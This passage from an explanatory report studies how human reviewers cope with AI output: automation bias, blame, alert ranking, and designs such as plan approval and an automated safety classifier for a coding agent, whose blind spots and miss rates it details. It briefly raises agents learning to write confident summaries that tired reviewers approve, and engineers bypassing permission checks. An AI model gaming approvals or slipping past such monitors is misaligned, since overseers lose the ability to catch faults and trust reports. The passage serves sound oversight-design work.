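In most of the choice experiments, shoppers made only one decision or a handful, so the results can't show what happens after a thousand. The Swedish nurses' calls are much better evidence on the effects of repetition, even though no AI was involved.

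### Accountability and automation bias

Holding people accountable can make them check more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions. An employer who holds reviewers accountable only for speed can't expect the same benefit.

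It may also be hard to create this effect among professionals. In a small experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with, so this doesn't show that an employer could produce the same feeling with a new policy.

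Accountability can be unfair if the reviewer has little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people tend to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. She bases this on cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, which illustrate the pattern but can't show how common it is.

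In an experiment by Awad and colleagues (2020), participants read about fatal crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. This matters for reviewers because every missed fault involves two mistakes, one by the AI and one by the person who approved its output.

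The blame may come as a surprise if reviewers feel less responsible when an AI advises them, as the Belgian officers and cadets did.

### Lopsided blame

Parikh and Lexa cite a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. They also report evidence that people consider radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had detected it. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings on file permanently, so a radiologist's disagreement with the AI would be easy to prove.

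Greater blame for missing a cancer that an AI flagged gives radiologists a reason to follow the AI even when they doubt it. Suppose a radiologist expects 50 times as much blame for a missed cancer as for an unnecessary follow-up test. To minimise expected blame, she should order the test whenever the chance of cancer is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If an AI flag on file doubles the blame for a miss, the threshold falls to 1 in 101, or about 1%. The extra blame makes her more willing to order tests, including some that patients don't need, without making her better at recognising cancer.

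Disagreeing with the AI can also take more work. Some radiologists now explain in their reports why they rejected an AI finding, which slows them down. Accountability may therefore reduce automation bias when reviewers answer for every kind of error, but increase it when rejecting the AI is riskier or takes more work than agreeing with it.

### Fear of harm and missing feedback

Shoppers who buy a jam they dislike usually find out soon afterward, but a reviewer who misses a fault may never hear of it, especially if the harm appears months later in another department. A wrongly rejected output is more likely to bring an immediate complaint from the person who wanted it. Reviewers could therefore learn to fear false alarms more than misses, even if misses do far more damage, though this is an inference. More feedback wouldn't automatically correct this bias, since the experiments on rare targets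 linked feedback to a stronger tendency to answer "absent".

Fear of harming others may also lead people to defer. Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked participants whether to allow a drug that would help some patients and harm others. Those who had to justify their decision were more inclined to delay it or pass it to someone else. People also postponed important choices more often in the shopping and planning experiments. But participants in the drug study could avoid responsibility by waiting, and many reviewers can't. If a bleeding patient gets worse while the scan waits for a second opinion, the physician who requested that opinion may be blamed for the delay.

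## Designs that lighten the reviewer's load

An employer can relieve an overloaded reviewer by asking for fewer decisions, giving some decisions to software or colleagues, or changing what the reviewer sees before deciding. Most of these designs also move work or risk elsewhere, and only some have been tested.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan before it edits any code. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer can then approve the plan and let an automated check review the steps, approve it and review each edit themselves, or tell the agent to keep planning. They can also edit the plan in a text editor.

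Approving a plan once can replace dozens of prompts, although the developer has more to read. This works only if the plan describes what the agent goes on to do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. But a plan to "remove old branches" may not show whether the agent will also delete the copies on a shared server. A developer who approves it and leaves the rest to the automated check may never see the deletion command.

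Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions, but this gap could arise even if they review both with equal care. A developer who objects to 3% of individual choices, and rejects a plan if they object to any choice in it, would reject 39% of plans that contain 16 independent choices (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Researchers could measure care more directly by planting the same fault in some plans and some single-action prompts, then comparing how often users catch it.

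Batch review applies the same idea to finished work. At Adobe and Nuro, agents work without routine prompts and engineers review the completed pull requests. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted its automated check, developers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests. This may be because the most productive developers adopted it first, but any real increase gives their colleagues more to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each human reviewer already had about twice as many pull requests as before.

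### An automated check for routine actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with this automated check. It deals with each action in a fixed order:

1. The developer's own rules come first. They can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any program.
2. The agent can read files and edit those in its working directory without review, apart from some protected locations.
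3. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that judges the action before it runs.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and malicious instructions on a web page don't reach the classifier directly.

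By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and force pushes, which can overwrite colleagues' work. The developer can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and its target. For example, permission to force-push has to include the name of the branch. Each approval normally covers only one action. The classifier should never approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. A developer who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

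Auto mode pauses and the prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes once the developer approves the prompted action. When Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance. A return to manual approval therefore suggests that the agent keeps trying something risky or that the classifier lacks information about the developer's systems. Anthropic says missing information is the usual reason.

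The check in that test had two stages. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower stage rechecked every action the filter flagged. The second stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The next table applies these rates to an invented set of 20,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and assumes that every flagged action goes to the developer.

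| | Prompts for the developer | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No screening** | 20,000 | 100 | 0 |
| **Fast filter only** | 1,785 | 93 | 7 |
| **Both stages** | 163 | 83 | 17 |

With both stages, about half of the remaining prompts are dangerous, compared with 1 in 200 without screening, so the developer has a much better reason to read each one. In practice, auto mode sends most blocks back to the agent rather than to the developer, who sees even fewer prompts as a result.

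The check caught far more planted commands than paid testers did, though the study was Anthropic's own. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise a force push. Developers who stop approving actions one by one therefore need to word their instructions more carefully. Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

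### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Auto mode decides which actions look dangerous. A designer can also ask which cases a person would judge better than the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with online participants who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted the estimates against known answers, so about 70% of statements with an estimate of 70% were true.

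Their method requires only one curve, V(x), which is the share of cases people get right when the AI's estimate is x. An AI that decided alone would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so the system should automate a case when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they should decide those cases. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI alone. The researchers then tested five arrangements with 2,000 new participants. The times below are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.

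| Who decides | Correct | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 |
| People who see one of three AI ratings | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 |

Automating the cases where the AI was confident cut the time people spent by more than half and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, compared with showing people every estimate. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so human review still improved accuracy.

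In the first stage of the experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certain to be true than when it gave a 50% chance. This is a sensible way to save effort, but participants didn't simply accept the AI's answer. They gave too much weight to their own impressions, and 16% of the statements they called definitely true were false. People asked to confirm a confident AI's answer may therefore check it only briefly and then change it without good reason.

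The cut-offs would be dangerous to copy. An AI that decides alone when its estimate is 69% is wrong 31% of the time, which an insurer could hardly accept for refused claims. Automation was the better choice in the study only because untrained participants made even more mistakes. Experts with access to the full file might do better, so they should receive more cases. Agarwal and colleagues also gave both kinds of error equal weight, whereas missing a bleed is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

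Selective routing also leaves people with only hard cases. The fact-checkers worked for less than about an hour, so their results can't show how reviewers would cope with months of hard cases.

### Putting the serious alerts first

If a reviewer still receives more alerts than they can read, ranking them can put the important ones at the top. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine's security display that lists hidden malicious software alongside a notice about outdated printer firmware. The crew can't fix some of the problems at sea, and some alerts never clear.

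A survey by Vectra AI found that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. By these figures, the teams handled about 1,480 alerts a day, and about 760 of the total were genuine. If a system ranked every genuine alert above the false ones, the teams could reach all the genuine alerts without working any faster.

Real rankings contain errors, and severity alone is a poor basis for ranking alerts. An alert with a 1% chance of causing 100 hours of damage has an expected loss of 1 hour, while one with a 50% chance of causing 6 hours of damage has an expected loss of 3 hours. Sorting by severity would put the first alert on top, even though the second should be reviewed sooner.

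In the clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, clinicians who had dismissed a drug warning almost never accepted it when it appeared again. Hiding repeat warnings until something about the patient changes would probably save time at little risk. But the clinics' records can't show whether clinicians would accept more of the important warnings if the software ranked them. Testing this would require a trial that assigns ranked and unranked lists at random. The trial would also have to follow up the warnings at the bottom of the lists, because when a busy clinician never reaches a warning, the effect is the same as rejecting it.

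### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Some designs deliberately add effort. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by requiring their own answer first or by delaying its advice. It is meant to reduce deference to the AI rather than workload.

In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, people solved alien-medicine puzzles under time pressure. Those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation accepted fewer faulty recommendations (44% instead of 59%) but needed 14 seconds more per puzzle. Over 100 puzzles with 40 faulty recommendations, they would accept about 18 faulty ones instead of 24, but need 23 more minutes. That is about 4 minutes for each mistake avoided, which is well worth it for a brain scan but not for a typing error.

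Without time pressure, answering first added only 3 seconds per puzzle, but it reduced agreement with faulty advice by only 5 percentage points. The design seems to have helped most under time pressure.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting reviewers choose whether and when to see the AI's answer, or asking them at high-stakes moments what assumption their approval depends on. They acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Repetition is also a problem, because a reviewer asked the same question 100 times a day will probably start typing the same reply.

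Answering first is also impractical when the output is long, since a developer can't write 500 lines of code before reading the agent's version. They could instead note which files the change should affect and then look for surprises. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding the AI's estimate on uncertain cases made almost no difference to accuracy, so it may be easiest to let people form their own view in those cases.

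### Breaks, test items and load-aware routing

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and sharing long or high-stakes work among several people, but they report no results for these measures. Breaks would help only if fatigue is the problem, and the Swedish helpline study found no sign of fatigue. Rotation can also help reviewers keep their skills if they sometimes do the task without AI. A physician who regularly reads scans unaided is more likely to keep the skill needed to judge the AI's reading, although those scans will take longer.

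Another proposal is to plant known faults and see whether reviewers catch them. This has some laboratory support. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, students found more rare targets when extra trials made targets seem more common. If a reviewer handles 480 outputs a day and 1 in 500 is faulty, the reviewer sees about one fault a day. Planting a fault in 1 of every 50 outputs adds about 10 more, which makes faults 11 times as common.

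Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, rotation or retraining when they miss planted faults. But ten planted faults a day are too few to judge anyone reliably. If four misses in a day trigger a break, a reviewer who normally catches 80% of faults will have to take a break through bad luck on 12% of days. If the catch rate falls to 50%, the rule will trigger a break on about 83% of days. An unnecessary break does little harm, but a formal warning on the same evidence would be unfair. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a measure can stop being useful once people have to meet it. The employer also needs a reliable way to remove every planted fault that a reviewer approves.

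Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the work to the reviewer's circumstances. On their submarine, software would estimate how busy the operator is from the vessel's data, not body sensors. More than 15 nearby vessels or other contacts, or three manoeuvres within an hour, would count as high load. The system would then choose whether to handle an alert itself, show the operator its riskiest step, request a full check, or pass the alert to a team on shore.

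Showing an operator fewer alerts during a crisis could hide an attack when it would do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues therefore estimate the risk of attack separately. When load is high, the system would hide only low-value alerts, and it would be quicker to involve a person when outside connections are active. They also want to record everything the system handles alone and require people to review a sample. All of this is untested, and they call the link between the vessel's data and the quality of human review a hypothesis.

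### A real option to defer

A reviewer who can't decide needs a visible way to pass on the case, someone to receive it and a safe default while it waits. On the submarine, the option to consult the shore team would disappear whenever the vessel couldn't communicate. It makes sense for other systems to hide the option too when nobody can receive the case, because a reviewer who sends cases to an unattended inbox will think someone else is dealing with them.

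The team that receives escalated cases also needs enough time. Suppose ten clerks each handle 60 claims a day and escalate 5% of them. A senior colleague who spends 20 minutes on each escalated claim would need 10 hours a day, or 6 hours if the clerks escalated 3%. An employer that wants clerks to escalate more has to provide the senior staff first and stop judging clerks only by how many claims they close.

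Claude Code already has some of these features. If the automated check returns no verdict, the software blocks the action. It also lists many blocked actions under a "Recently blocked" tab, where the developer can approve them later. The agent can continue with other work in the meantime, so the developer can postpone the decision without stopping the agent or letting the action through.

Developers can also tell the agent to wait for their review before deploying code. According to Anthropic, the classifier then blocks deployment until the developer lifts the condition, even if the agent concludes that the review has taken place. But this instruction exists only in the conversation and can disappear when Claude Code condenses older messages, so a permanent rule is safer for anything important.

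For a patient with a suspected bleed, neither treating nor waiting is safe, so the hospital needs a time limit and a named doctor who decides if the senior radiologist doesn't reply. Deadlines may also be needed where waiting is harmless. In planning experiments by Krijnen and colleagues, people tended to postpone important choices more often than less important ones, so an easy option to defer could fill the queue with the cases that matter most unless each one has a deadline.

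### When the AI should ask

The AI can reduce the load by asking fewer and better questions. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) says the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the effects of their actions.

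In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic warns against checking in or asking questions more than a simple task requires. It also warns against actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when a user requests them.

None of this guidance gives an exact threshold, but the earlier inequality for checking suggests one. An agent should ask when

r × L > c

where r is the chance that its guess is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong guess and c is the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose an interruption takes one minute. If there is a 10% chance that the user wants to keep the branches on the shared server, and restoring them would take two hours, guessing loses 12 minutes on average. The agent should ask. If there is a 40% chance that the user would prefer another name for a variable, and changing it takes one minute, guessing loses only 24 seconds. The agent should choose a name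 and carry on, although it is less sure about the name than about the branches.

Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. This reduces interruptions, but the classifier's typical mistake is to treat the user as having consented when they haven't. A short question about the branches would settle a case like that.

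Grouping questions can also save time. Suppose a developer needs 40 seconds to get back into the task and 20 seconds to answer each question. Answering five questions separately takes 5 minutes, while answering them together takes 2 minutes and 20 seconds. But the questions must be able to wait safely. If the agent guesses the first answer and builds on it for an hour, a wrong guess may waste more time than the grouping saved.

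A reasonable design for the insurance clerk would offer two or three actions, recommend one and give the reason. But a recommendation can make her less likely to form her own view, and the invented explanations in the hotel-review experiment could be convincing for either answer. A study of security analysts working with a language model, cited by Conklin and colleagues, recommended showing evidence instead of recommendations. The clerk's system could show the policy page that supports each action and flag the fact it could not confirm, so that she knows where to look first.

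The AI's statement of uncertainty can be simple. In the fact-checking experiment, three levels worked as well as exact probabilities, but the researchers had checked the estimates behind those levels against the truth. Without such a check, a statement like "I'm fairly confident" may only give the reviewer another reason to approve.

### Does friction help or overload people?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents need more friction, meaning deliberate points where the user has to stop and think. An agent that usually works well gives its overseer little practice and little reason to pay attention. The overseer's skills and awareness then decline, even though the rare remaining failures require them most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

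Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. The researchers present this feedback loop as a possibility, not something they have observed.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine leaves users to judge the results, while an agent takes actions that users have to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This reply may be too pessimistic, because experienced Claude Code users do supervise differently, giving fewer approvals and interrupting more often. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations may not solve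 the problem, because explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. They add that nobody has demonstrated AI so well aligned that it needs no oversight, and that training on the ratings of inattentive users could reward the wrong behaviour.

The main argument against friction is that it takes time from people who already have too little. A reviewer who needs 3 minutes per output can check 20 an hour. An extra minute of reflection reduces that to 15. If the reviewer used to catch 60% of the faults in the outputs they checked, they now have to catch 80% to find as many faults per hour. Friction can also lead people to remove the safeguard. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome permission prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks.

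Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, batch review and limits on what an agent may do without approval, all of which leave people with fewer decisions. The disagreement is about where to spend the reviewer's time. In the earlier example of 20,000 actions, an extra minute of thought for every action would take 333 hours, compared with less than 3 hours for only the 163 actions that both stages flag.

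No one would review the 17 dangerous actions that the automated check misses. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged actions would rarely catch them, since even a sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average. Reviewers could still use a sample that size to find out whether the check has become much worse, which they couldn't learn from the flagged actions, however carefully they reviewed them.
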